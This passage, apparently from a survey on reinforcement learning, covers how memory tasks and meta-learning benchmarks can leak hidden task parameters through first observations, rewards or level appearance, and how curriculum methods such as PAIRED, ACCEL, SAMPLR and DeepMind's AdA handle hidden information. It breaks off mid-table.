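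### Cues in an unfamiliar code

A cue helps only if the agent can interpret it. Suppose that a lamp replaces the sign and stays in view for the whole episode. The prize moves at random between attempts, and the lamp's colour indicates where it is. In each episode, either red means left and green means right, or the reverse, with equal probability. The task parameter is now this code. No observation shows it, so the task is never-revealed even though the lamp is always on. The agent has to guess at its first attempt, but it can infer the code from the result, so the best policy earns 9.5, while a reactive policy earns 5.

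Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' version of the Harlow experiment, the agent can see both images but can find out which one brings a reward only by choosing one.

In the Rune T-Maze, an agent applies rules it learned in training rather than inferring new ones. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, added "runes" to the corridor of a T-maze. One rune reverses the correct turn, and another cancels the next rune. The agent has to combine the original cue with the runes it crosses. Their new agent, ALER, which adds a separate memory to an LSTM, succeeded in at least 99% of test episodes on all five combinations of runes, while a memoryless agent stayed between 41% and 51%. Each rune keeps its meaning throughout training, and the researchers trained separate agents for each combination, so the agents learned what the runes meant in training and only had to apply it during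 an episode. If the effects of the runes changed between episodes, the agent would have to discover them by trial.

### Rules that change midway

In some tasks, the agent sees a cue when the rule changes. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors, each with a new sign that makes the previous one obsolete. With ten corridors of random length up to 10, the LSTM agent succeeded in every test episode, while GTrXL, a transformer agent, succeeded in only 1%. The paper suggests that the LSTM's gate for discarding old information explains the gap. Replacing a stored bit is harder than keeping it, but the agent still doesn't have to learn anything from the outcome of a turn.

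An agent needs outcomes to detect an unannounced change. Suppose the prize in the two-door game moves to the other door once, after the fifth attempt. In version C, an agent that relies on the sign it saw at the start wins five prizes and then none. In version B, the move makes an agent that stays with a winning door and switches after a loss miss one more prize, so it earns 8.5 on average.

Even so, an agent that learned version B perfectly may fail to notice the switch. In training, it never found its chosen door empty after the first attempt. Its belief therefore gives that event a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined when such an event happens. The network's behavior then depends on how it extrapolates. Designers who want the agent to notice such changes should include them in training, as Wang and colleagues did with bandits whose odds shifted during the episode.

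### How researchers classify memory

Existing classifications mostly sort tasks by other features. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) borrows two terms from psychology, using "declarative memory" for information that helps within one attempt in one environment and "procedural memory" for skills that carry over between attempts or environments. It further divides declarative memory into short-term and long-term. A task calls for short-term memory if the delay between an event and the decision that depends on it is shorter than the agent's context length, which is the number of past steps the agent can process at once, and for long-term memory if the delay is longer.

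A task in which an agent must remember a cue until the end of a corridor can test how far back the agent remembers. In one experiment, a transformer agent with a context of 14 steps seemed to do well when the corridor's length varied, because the short corridors hid the limit of its memory. It failed when the corridor was fixed at 21 steps, so that the cue always lay outside the context.

But the classification doesn't separate storing from inferring. Versions B and C fall in the same class because they have the same number of variants and attempts. Mortar Mayhem and Mystery Path differ only in their delays, 38 to 218 steps in Mortar Mayhem and 8 to 26 in Mystery Path. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) describes both games by pairing each decision with the earlier observation it depends on. That observation displays a command in Mortar Mayhem,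 while in Mystery Path it is a neighbouring square, and the pairing doesn't record that the agent chose to go there.

Two benchmarks from 2025 also don't separate remembering a cue from inferring a rule. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) collects tasks on which memory improves performance, and versions B and C both meet this criterion. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) offers 32 robotic tasks in 12 categories and notes that many studies make a task partially observable by adding noise or masking part of the state. Masking can make memory necessary even when there is no task parameter to infer. For example, if a designer masks velocities, the agent can usually recover them from two successive positions, as Ni and colleagues point out.

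Sorting the tasks by where the answer comes from gives a different picture:

| Task | Source of the answer | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze, Mortar Mayhem | A cue at the start | Store it |
| Active T-maze | A cue away from the start | Find it and store it |
| Endless T-Maze | A new cue in each corridor | Replace the old cue |
| Rune T-Maze | A cue and runes with fixed meanings | Update the stored cue |
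| Color-Cubes, hardest level | Old colours and new positions | Work out which cube moved |
| Bandits, Mystery Path | Results of the agent's own actions | Experiment and update |

Color-Cubes comes from the same paper as the Endless T-Maze. The agent has to fetch cubes of a given colour while other cubes jump to new places. At the hardest level, it sees the new positions but not the colours, so it has to infer which cube moved, which it can do without experimenting. All the agents scored zero on this level, but they also scored zero on the middle level, where they see the colours again after each jump, so the result doesn't show whether they could have made the inference.

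Most of the well-known memory tasks belong at the top of the table. Pleines and colleagues complained in 2022 that most only require an agent to remember a cue from the start of the episode, and *ALER* repeats the complaint in 2026. So an agent could do well on many memory benchmarks without inferring anything from the results of its actions.

### What a good score on a cue task establishes

A high enough success rate can prove that an agent remembers, and *ALER* gives the exact limit on success for a given amount of memory. If K answers are equally likely, nothing at the moment of decision reveals the correct one, and the agent's memory can take M different values, then the agent chooses correctly with probability at most min(1, M/K). A memoryless agent has M = 1, so a success rate reliably above 1/K shows that the agent has stored something.

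A bad score is harder to interpret. The same paper includes a maze with eight branches, where the agent needs only three bits. Without any runes, none of the eight kinds of agent succeeded in more than 3% of episodes on average, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The rewards help explain this, since a random choice of branch loses 0.75 on average and waiting until time runs out loses only 0.20. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use the cue therefore does better by never choosing.

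Success also doesn't show how the agent got the answer. In another of Bakker's tasks, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, and in some episodes the left and right controls were swapped. An input indicated the mode, normal or swapped, for the first second only. Two of ten LSTM agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely in both modes, and the others managed hundreds or thousands of steps. Bakker concludes that they remembered the mode, but they might also have worked it out again, since an agent that keeps track of its pushes can tell the mode from the cart's movement.

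In version C, an agent that only follows the sign and an agent that also has the fallback rule from version A (switch doors after finding one empty) both earn the full 10. If the designers install a sign that names the wrong door, the agent with the rule earns 9 and the agent that only follows the sign earns 0. A perfect score in version C is therefore compatible with inner learning but is not evidence for it.

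## What the first observation gives away, and how designers control it

So far, the sign in the two-door game has been either perfectly reliable or missing, but in many environments the first observation gives only partial information about the task parameter. Suppose a sign stays visible for the whole episode, always points to the same door, and is right with probability q, where q is at least ½. The calculation is the same as when the prize is more often behind one door than the other, with the sign pointing to the more likely door. An agent with a memory earns 9 + q on average and a reactive agent 10q, so the value of memory is 9(1 − q).

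This is 4.5 when the sign is useless (q = ½), as in version B, and 0 when it is perfect, as in version A. At q = 0.9 the value is 0.9, a fifth of what it is without the sign. The task is still hidden, since no single observation shows the winning door for certain, but most of the incentive to learn from the first attempt is gone.

### Three ways to measure what is hidden

The usual measure of a hint is mutual information. Before the agent sees anything, its uncertainty about the task parameter θ is the entropy H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ), which is 1 bit for two equally likely doors. After it sees the first observation O, an average uncertainty of H(θ | O) remains. The mutual information is the difference:

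I(θ; O) = H(θ) − H(θ | O)

A sign that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits. This is about half as much information as a perfect sign carries, yet it removes four fifths of the value of memory. A sign that is right 75% of the time carries only 0.19 bits and removes half of that value. A leak that is small in bits can therefore have a large effect on what training rewards.

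Another measure is how many steps the agent needs to work out the parameter. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) studies m-step decodable POMDPs, in which the last m observations and the actions between them determine the hidden state. If m is 1, the agent can rely on the current observation without any memory. If m is 2, it also needs the previous observation and the action that followed it.

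If each attempt counts as a step, version C is ten-step decodable, because on the last attempt the agent has to look back to the first one to find the sign. Strictly, version B is not m-step decodable for any m, because the definition also covers the first step, when the agent has seen only two unmarked doors. For hidden task parameters, it is more useful to count the steps until the whole history determines the parameter, which takes one attempt in version B. In a bandit with random payouts, the agent is never completely certain, so the count needs a threshold, such as the first pull after which the agent's best guess is right 99% of the time. The count also depends on how the agent behaves, since an agent that always takes a safe option may never learn the parameter.

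The third measure is the value of memory itself. The versions of the two-door game show that none of the three can stand in for the others:

| Version | Bits in the first observation | When the history settles the winning door | Value of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: permanent sign, always right | 1 | At once | 0 |
| Permanent sign, right 90% of the time | 0.53 | After one attempt | 0.9 |
| B: no sign | 0 | After one attempt | 4.5 |
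| B with a safe door worth 0.96 | 0 | After one attempt at a risky door | 0 |
| C: sign at the first attempt only | 1 | At once | 4.5 |

Only the value of memory shows whether an agent gains anything by using its history, but versions B and C have the same value of memory and differ in the first column. A designer who wants an agent to infer something from its own actions should therefore look for both a high value of memory and little information in the first observation.

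Information in the first observation helps the agent only if it is about a parameter that affects which actions are best. If each of 200 levels has its own wallpaper, the first frame gives log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information about which level it is. Whether this information helps the agent depends on what else varies with the level.

### Testing first frames with a classifier

Leakage is information about a supposedly hidden parameter that reaches the agent without the intended inference. In the belief formula of Humplik and colleagues, leakage through the first observation has its own term. Before the agent has acted, the formula reduces to

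b₀(w) ∝ p(w) p₀(x₀ | w)

where p₀(x₀ | w) is the probability of starting in state x₀ if the task is w. If this probability is the same for every task, it cancels and the agent begins with the frequencies of the task distribution. Wan, Peng and Gangwani (2021), in *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, build this into their definition by giving all tasks the same distribution of starting states. Other definitions don't. Beck and colleagues let the starting states differ between tasks, in which case the first observation can be informative even if the designers never meant it to be.

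Designers seldom know these probabilities for images, but they can estimate the leak. They record the first frame of several thousand episodes, along with the parameter that the simulator used. They then train a classifier to predict the parameter from the frame and test it on episodes it hasn't seen. If its average log loss on those episodes is ℓ bits, then

I(θ; O) ≥ H(θ) − ℓ

The inequality holds because the expected loss equals the unavoidable uncertainty H(θ | O) plus a nonnegative penalty for errors in the classifier's probabilities. For the sign that is right 90% of the time, a classifier that gives the indicated door a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.47 bits, which reveals the full leak of 0.53 bits. A classifier that gives that door a probability of 0.99 is just as accurate but overconfident, and its loss of 0.68 bits establishes a leak of only 0.32 bits.

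Apart from sampling error, the estimate can only be too low, so a classifier that does better than the base rate proves that there is a leak. A classifier that fails proves little, because it may be too simple or may have seen too few frames. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time, independently, and the prize is behind the left door when both are on or both are off, and behind the right door otherwise. Neither lamp alone carries any information, so a linear classifier trained on the log loss ends up giving each door a probability of ½, even though the two lamps together determine where the prize is. A reinforcement learning agent that trains a larger network on millions of frames can find a pattern that the classifier missed. A test of first frames also can't detect information that leaks at the second step.

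Designers can also train a memoryless agent and compare its reward with the most that such an agent should earn. In version B that maximum is 5, so a memoryless agent that reliably earns 6 has found a hint. Here, too, a low score is weak evidence that there are no hints, because the agent may have failed to learn.

### Levels that the agent can recognize

In a finite training set, the first observation can reveal a hidden parameter even if nothing in the generator connects the two. For example, version B might come in 200 training levels, each with its own wallpaper and a winning door that the designers chose by coin toss. Wallpaper and winning door are unrelated over all possible levels, but each wallpaper in the training set goes with only one door, so a reactive agent can memorize in its weights which door wins for each wallpaper. That agent earns 10 in training, which gives it no reason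 to adapt, and earns 5 on new levels.

*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in a maze where the agent sees only the neighbouring tiles. A trail of blue tiles leads to the goal in every level, but the agent can recognize one training level from its first observation and take a shortcut that exists only there. If a new level begins with the same view, the agent is likely to follow the old shortcut and miss the goal.

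They also measured how well agents distinguish levels after training. They trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, using a network without recurrence. A linear classifier then predicted the level from the activations of the network's last shared layer. It was right 49% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92% in Miner to 12% in Leaper.

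The network had no memory, so all of this information came from single frames. However, the frames came from the whole course of play, so the result doesn't measure how much the first frame reveals. The training and test frames also had to come from the same 200 levels, because the classifier could not have learned a label for a new level.

Garcin and colleagues found that agents whose activations carried more information about the level tended to have a larger gap between training and test scores, with a correlation of 0.6. This fits a bound on the gap that they take from earlier work,

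gap ≤ √(2D² I / |L|)

where I is the mutual information between level and policy, |L| is the number of training levels, and D limits the size of the returns. More levels or less information about them makes the bound tighter.

In the game Bigfish, an agent may benefit from recognizing the level, which determines when and where fish enter the screen. Most backgrounds look alike, but a few are distinctive, and Garcin and colleagues suggest that an agent can use the distinctive ones to recall which fish are coming. This interpretation comes from looking at the levels, but another of their results supports it. When they sampled training levels according to how badly the agent predicted its own return, the classifier's accuracy in Bigfish dropped from 66.5% to 17.2%, and the score on new levels rose from 4.2 to 11.5. The same change made no real difference in Maze, where the whole layout is on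 the screen and the levels are easy to tell apart.

Reducing this information doesn't always help. When the researchers favoured levels that were hard for the classifier to identify, its average accuracy fell to 19%, but the agents also scored worse on the test than those trained with any other strategy. An agent that picks up less information about its level may also miss information it needs.

A high classifier score doesn't show that the agent's choices depend on the level, either. Agents of this type have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return and is used only in training. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared layers with agents that had a separate network for each. On Procgen, the separate actor network held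 20% less information about the level than the shared network, and the separate critic network held 35% more. Some of the level information that a classifier finds in shared layers may therefore help the critic predict returns.

They also prove that some information about the level can be unavoidable. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Even if its network kept only "accept" or "reject", levels with more defective parts would produce "reject" more often, so the activations would still carry information about the level. A score slightly above chance therefore doesn't show that the agent has memorized anything.

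### Other ways for a parameter to leak

In *Meta-World*, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) define a task by its reward function, the object's initial position and the target position, so the starting state reveals part of the task. They warn that if positions never varied, an agent could memorize that an object in one place is a door and an object in another is a drawer, so they vary the positions within each kind of task.

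The observation format has room for two objects, and the simulator fills the second object's entries with zeros if there is only one. An agent can therefore tell from its first observation whether the task has one object or two, even when the designers withhold the task's name.

Images give the designers less control over what the agent sees. Yu and colleagues recommend images for future versions, but caution that if the image reveals the task, agents will memorize the training tasks instead of learning to adapt. Ordinary rendering options can also matter. In some games, Procgen can paint the player's velocity into the frames, which a still picture normally doesn't show.

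Rewards can reveal a parameter just after the first observation. A dense reward, which changes at every step according to how close the agent is to success, makes training easier, but it also reveals the distance to a hidden goal. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a navigation task in which a point moves around a square and its reward is minus the squared distance to an unseen goal. One reward places the goal on a circle around the agent. Rewards from three positions that don't lie on a line determine the goal's location exactly, so an agent that can calculate it from them never has to search.

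The end of an attempt can also give the agent information about the task. In the same navigation task, an attempt stops after 100 steps or as soon as the agent is within 0.01 of the goal. An agent that remembers where it was when an attempt ended early knows the goal for the next one, even if it never sees a reward. In the assembly-line example, an episode without mistakes lasts as many steps as the level has parts. If the designers added a countdown to the observation, its first value would reveal the number of parts and help the agent identify the level.

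### The running cheetah

Several standard tests in meta-reinforcement learning use the "half-cheetah", a two-legged figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In one test it has to run at a target speed that it can't see, and in another it has to run either forwards or backwards. These tests are still in use. *METTA* (October 2026) describes the target-speed test as a task in which the agent must infer the target velocity from interaction.

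The agent can infer the target speed in one or two steps. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the target speed g lies between 0 and 2, an episode lasts 200 steps, and the reward at speed v is −|v − g|. If the cheetah starts from rest, its first reward is −g, which gives the agent the target after one step. At another speed, the reward may fit two targets. For example, at v = 0.5, a reward of −0.3 fits both 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent needs one more step at a different speed to tell which is correct.

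The three measures lead to very different conclusions about this task. The first observation carries no information about the target, and the agent can determine the target within a step or two. Yet the value of memory is large. If we ignore discounting and the time the cheetah needs to change speed, an agent that never sees its rewards does best to run at 1, the middle of the range, and loses 0.5 per step on average, or 100 in the episode. An agent that stands still for one step and uses the reward to work out the target loses 1 on average in that step and nothing afterwards.

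Even this value mostly disappears if the observation includes the previous reward, as it does in Beck and colleagues' formulation of meta-reinforcement learning. A feedforward network with that input could speed up from rest until the reward reaches zero, without storing the target. A recurrent agent that succeeds at this task may be doing the same thing, so a good score is weak evidence of inner learning.

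The cheetah tests also have narrow task distributions. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) calls both simplistic because the direction test has only two tasks and the speed test covers a small range of speeds, so the best policies resemble one another. Yu and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2019 and built Meta-World partly in response.

### What Meta-World hides

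Each Meta-World observation contains 39 numbers. Eighteen describe the current state of the gripper and objects, another 18 describe their state one step earlier, and the last three give the goal position. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the benchmark, states that agents see the goal in the multi-task tests, while the simulator replaces it with zeros in the meta-learning tests. Designers can therefore reveal or hide the goal by changing only these three numbers, while keeping the same robot and tasks. In both cases, even a network without recurrence has information from one step earlier, because the observation includes it.

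The published scores don't test the claim about hidden variants, because McLean and colleagues use different algorithms and different test tasks in the two settings. They test multi-task agents on their training tasks, and meta-learning agents on five held-out kinds of task. Either difference could explain a gap between the scores. Training one recurrent agent with the goal masked and another with it visible would isolate the effect of the goal.

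The simplest meta-learning test, ML1, may also leak the goal. The agent trains on one kind of task, such as pushing an object, with 50 random combinations of object and goal positions. The mask hides the goal, but the agent sees where the object starts. If each starting position always comes with the same goal, the agent could memorize the 50 pairs, as with the wallpapers. An agent that relied on this would do poorly on the test, which uses 50 new combinations.

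The mask also doesn't hide the reward. Meta-World's rewards are dense, so in the reaching task they depend on the gripper's distance from the hidden goal. The benchmark has used two sets of rewards, and McLean and colleagues keep both so that researchers can reproduce old results. The older reward for picking up and placing an object rises to about 1,200, while every newer reward stays between 0 and 10. The older rewards differ more in scale from task to task, which might help an agent recognize its task, but *RL²*, whose network receives the rewards as input, did much worse with them. McLean and colleagues attribute this to the network's difficulty with such large inputs, which suggests that an agent may be unable to use some of the information it receives.

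### The designer's controls

Masking is the most direct way to hide a parameter, but it has to cover everything that depends on the parameter. A designer who zeroes the goal should also check the starting positions, the unused entries, the camera image and the reward.

The next control is to break the link between the parameter and the level's appearance. In a small training set, the two can be correlated by chance even if designers choose them independently. In the wallpaper example, suppose ten levels share each wallpaper and a coin toss decides the winning door in each level. One door will usually win in more than half of the ten. An agent that memorizes the more common winner for each wallpaper is right 62% of the time on average, which lowers the value of memory from 4.5 to 3.4. Designers can avoid this by using every wallpaper equally often with each winning door, or by redrawing the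 winning door at random in every episode. In supervised learning, shuffling the labels between tasks serves the same purpose.

Delaying feedback keeps the agent from identifying the task after one step. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changed the cheetah's direction test so that rewards near the start don't indicate the right direction. The agent has to run out of a zone that extends 5 units each way, after which a single reward shows which direction is right. The existing methods failed this test. *RL²* had an average return of −0.7, compared with 477 when the researchers added a bonus for exploration during training. *MetaCURE* (2020) made Meta-World's reaching tasks harder in a similar way, by rewarding the agent only on success. Only one of the older methods it compared solved the tasks at all.

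Designers can sometimes keep a dense reward for the part of training that needs it. For one task, *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) used dense rewards to train the agents that collected the data, then replaced those rewards with sparse ones before another agent learned from the recordings. In another of its tasks, the reward function is the same in every variant, and the hidden parameter is a wind that pushes the agent. This stops the reward from revealing the hidden parameter, but if the wind simply adds to the agent's movement, one step is still enough to measure it.

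Delay also makes adaptation less valuable. Suppose the agent in version B learns the result of its first attempt only after d attempts. It guesses d times and then wins the other 10 − d, so it earns 10 − d/2, and the value of memory is 5 − d/2. This value is 4.5 when d = 1, as before, 2.5 when d = 5, and zero when the results arrive only after the tenth attempt. A designer who wants adaptation should therefore make the episode longer when making the feedback slower.

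Finally, a designer who doesn't want the agent to adapt can display the parameter on purpose, as Meta-World's multi-task tests do with the goal. The display has to stay in view, so that the agent doesn't need to remember it, and it has to be accurate. If it is right with probability q, the value of memory over N attempts is (N − 1)(1 − q). With q = 0.99 this is 0.09 for ten attempts but almost 10 for a thousand, so an error rate that is harmless in short episodes can make adaptation worthwhile in long ones. An agent that can read its goal may also still have to infer parameters that aren't displayed, such as the friction of the floor or the rules by which objects combine. DeepMind's generated world XLand hides those rules in some of its games.

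## Automatically generated levels and whether they hide anything

Designers who train an agent on millions of levels can't set up each one by hand. In unsupervised environment design, they supply a simulator with free parameters, such as wall positions or floor friction, and an algorithm chooses values that make useful training levels. Researchers often call this algorithm the teacher and the agent the student. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) formalized the approach in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*.

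Their model, the underspecified POMDP, adds a set Θ of free parameters to an ordinary POMDP. Two of its functions matter here:

- The transition function T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S) gives the probabilities of the next state, which depend on the state, the action and the free parameters.
- The observation function I: S → O determines what the agent sees in each state.

Choosing a value θ for the free parameters gives a specific POMDP, called a level. The definition allows θ to change at every step, but in most applications it stays fixed during an episode and is therefore a task parameter.

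Under this definition, the observation may or may not show θ. If the state includes the wall positions and the observation function I returns the whole state, the agent sees the whole maze. If I returns only the squares near the agent, most of the maze is hidden. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), which generates tasks and levels together, uses essentially the same definition. We therefore can't tell whether an agent had anything to infer just from knowing that a teacher generated its levels.

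### PAIRED and regret

The method that Dennis and colleagues propose, PAIRED, trains three networks: the student, a second agent called the antagonist, and an adversary that builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary chooses θ.
2. The student and the antagonist each play the resulting level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the student's regret, which is the best possible return on the level minus the student's return. The estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
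4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number and the student to reduce it.

An adversary that only minimized the student's reward could build mazes with no route to the goal. A PAIRED adversary gets no reward for such a maze, because the antagonist fails too. If faster solutions get more reward, the adversary gets the most for the easiest level that the student fails and the antagonist solves, so levels become harder as the student improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that the student's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly respond to the student as well as possible. Training may not reach such an equilibrium.

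In maze experiments, students trained with PAIRED solved two difficult hand-made mazes in 40% and 18% of attempts. Students trained against the reward-minimizing adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and students trained on random levels solved neither.

### Hard to do, or impossible to know

Regret compares the student with the best policy for a particular level, and that policy can be tailored to the level's θ. A student can therefore have high regret because it lacks skill or because it lacks information about θ.

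Suppose version A of the two-door game has an obstacle course in front of the doors, and the student gets through it on half of its attempts. It earns 5 on average out of a possible 10, so its average regret is 5, and it needs to move better to reduce that. In version B, which has no obstacles and no sign, a reactive student also earns 5 on average and has the same regret, but it needs a memory to do better.

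Some of the regret in version B is also permanent. Even a perfect student has to guess on its first attempt, so it earns 9.5 on average and has a regret of 0.5. PAIRED's estimate includes a similar gap when the student and the antagonist play equally well. If both play version B perfectly and the antagonist plays five times, the antagonist's best return is 10 unless all five first guesses are wrong. Its expected best return is therefore 9.97, and the estimated regret averages 0.47 even though neither agent has anything left to learn.

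The teacher can also change how much the student gains from memory. A reactive student that always opens the left door has a regret of 10 when the prize is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. If the teacher responds by generating only right-door levels, the student can switch to always opening the right door, and memory has no value while the teacher keeps generating only those levels. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses a door at random and then adapts to what it observes, but training may alternate between always opening the left door and always opening the right without finding this policy.

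### Level replay and ACCEL

Because teacher networks are hard to train, *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) does without one and reuses levels that still seem useful. Before each episode, the algorithm decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. It draws replayed levels from the distribution

P_replay = (1 − ρ) P_S + ρ P_C

where P_S favours levels with high scores, P_C favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, and ρ sets the balance. The score measures how wrong the agent's predictions of its own return were. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) extended the theory of PAIRED to level replay. In the resulting version, the student plays new levels only so that the algorithm can score them, and trains only on replayed ones.

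Random sampling seldom produces intricate levels. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore edits levels that have already proved useful. It first fills a buffer with levels and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose at random between a new level and one from the buffer.
2. If the level is new, let the student play it without training, and store it if its score is high enough.
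3. If the level comes from the buffer, train the student on it. Then make a small change, such as adding or removing a wall, let the student play the edited level without training, and update the buffer with both scores.

This works if small edits change regret only slightly, so that edited versions of a useful level tend to be useful too. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced mazes with more walls and longer solutions than the other methods. Its students solved nearly all the held-out mazes, while those trained with level replay, the next best method, solved less than 80%.

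Replay scores have the same weakness as regret. Before its first attempt in version B, a perfect agent correctly predicts a return of 9.5. A win raises the expected total to 10 and a loss lowers it to 9, so the prediction is off by 0.5 either way. ACCEL's score counts only outcomes that are better than predicted, so a lucky guess would still count. A perfect agent makes no such error in version A.

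*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts a newer score that favours "learnable" levels, which the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. If version B allowed only one attempt, an agent would win half the time however long it trained, so the level would always look learnable even when the agent had nothing more to learn from it.

### What the usual test environments hide

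In the PAIRED and ACCEL mazes, the student sees only a small area around itself, so the layout is a hidden parameter, and both studies used recurrent students. But the rules never change: walls always block the way and the goal always looks the same. The student therefore has to explore and remember, but never has to work out how the world responds to its actions. The task resembles a larger version of the active T-maze. It may not need much memory, since following one wall is enough to find the way out of a maze without loops.

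If the student could see the same maze in full on the screen, nothing about it would be hidden. The teacher could still make it harder by lengthening the route, but the student would only need to plan a path.

In another experiment by Dennis and colleagues, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper at every step. The students were feedforward networks, so they had to learn one way of hopping that withstood many forces. When Dennis and colleagues then varied the hopper's mass and the friction of the ground, PAIRED students performed better than students trained against a reward-minimizing adversary. This is evidence that the PAIRED students were more robust, which does not require them to adapt.

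### Curricula that distort hidden parameters

A teacher that favours some levels also changes how often each value of a hidden parameter occurs. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) study this in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. After a history τ, the value of a policy π is proportional to

Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ) V(π | τ, θ)

and the curriculum changes only P(θ). If the history leaves one possible θ, the sum has a single term and P(θ) no longer affects which policy is best. The distortion therefore matters only while the agent is still uncertain, provided that the curriculum includes every level that can occur in use. Jiang and colleagues note that curricula over goals escape the problem when the agent observes its goal.

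Version B shows both cases. Suppose the prize is behind the left door in 90% of real episodes, but the curriculum puts it on the right more than half the time. The agent learns to try the right door first and earns 9.1 in real use instead of 9.9. It loses reward only on the first attempt, because the result reveals where the prize is. In version A, the same distortion doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

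Jiang and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and nothing shows which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana 10, and the apple is correct 70% of the time. Always choosing the banana therefore earns 3.0 on average, against 2.1 for the apple. Level replay kept changing how often each fruit was correct, and agents trained with it did worst. Agents trained on random levels reached a return of only about 1. The best agents trained with a curriculum that controlled the rooms but always drew the correct fruit at the true 70/30 frequencies. Since the agent eats only once, the task hides a parameter without rewarding adaptation to it.

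Fixing the frequencies works less well when an agent needs to practice rare conditions. In a second experiment, a car drove on tracks with invisible black ice, on which it could neither accelerate nor brake. The share of icy tiles, a hidden parameter that a driver could infer, varied between tracks and averaged one in sixteen. If 8 of the first 20 tiles are icy, the best estimate for the rest of the track is 25%.

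The correction, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose unusually icy tracks but changes what the student learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice according to its true probabilities, given what has happened so far. It then carries out the student's action, and the student trains on the resulting reward and next state. On new tracks with the usual amount of ice, SAMPLR scored 616, ordinary level replay 543, and the method with fixed frequencies 618. With ice on 40% of tiles, SAMPLR scored 195, ordinary level replay 43, and the fixed-frequency method 75. Students trained with ordinary level replay had seen too little ice, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore more regret.

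Designers can use SAMPLR only if they know the true frequencies and can reset the simulator to any state. The experiment measured performance on unfamiliar tracks, so it does not show whether the car drove differently after discovering ice.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The clearest case of a generated curriculum with hidden rules is AdA (Adaptive Agent), from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023). AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees through a first-person camera. In the original XLand, a task combines a game, a world and possibly other players (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). XLand 2.0 adds "production rules", partly inspired by the earlier benchmark Alchemy. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other.

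The agent always receives a description of its goal, but the description of the rules may be incomplete. The designers can hide an entire rule, hide one object wherever it occurs in the rules, or hide the condition that the objects must meet, such as touching. The generator chooses the method and the hidden parts at random, so the training tasks vary in how much of the rules the agent can see.

To build a single-player task, the generator chooses a goal and a chain of rules that leads to it. It then adds up to ten distracting objects and some dead-end rules, which can make the task unsolvable. The objects needed for the first rule are in the world from the start, so when there are few distractors, the starting objects reveal part of the answer even if the rule is hidden.

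An episode is one to six attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. It used a Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps activations from earlier steps, which gave it a memory of about 1,800 steps.

AdA's curriculum was a version of level replay with an archive of 1,000 tasks. The team scored each task by the agent's prediction errors on the last attempt only, which worked better than using the first attempt or the average. They suggest that errors on early attempts often result from exploration rather than a poor policy. Scoring only the last attempt deals with the problem in version B, where a perfect agent makes a prediction error on its first attempt but none on its last.

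The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, comparing its scores on the last attempt of episodes that allowed between 1 and 13 attempts. On over 80% of the tasks, its score rose with more attempts. With a single attempt, it did as well as an agent trained only on single-attempt episodes. On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA and a group of 100 human players improved at similar rates with more attempts.

In one of these tasks, Wrong Pair Disappears, the player needs a black cube that doesn't exist yet. One hidden rule creates it and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tried different combinations in its first attempts, then repeated the one that worked and became faster. The tasks in another group have the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the start. In one of them, AdA normally tried various objects first, but after watching a demonstration through its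 own camera, it used the correct rule at once. This is good evidence that it had been trying objects to find the rule.

The overall improvement is weaker evidence because AdA could improve by remembering routes even if all the rules were visible. It cannot see the whole world at once, and objects start in the same places on every attempt.

The team also varied parts of the training:

| What changed | Settings | Result |
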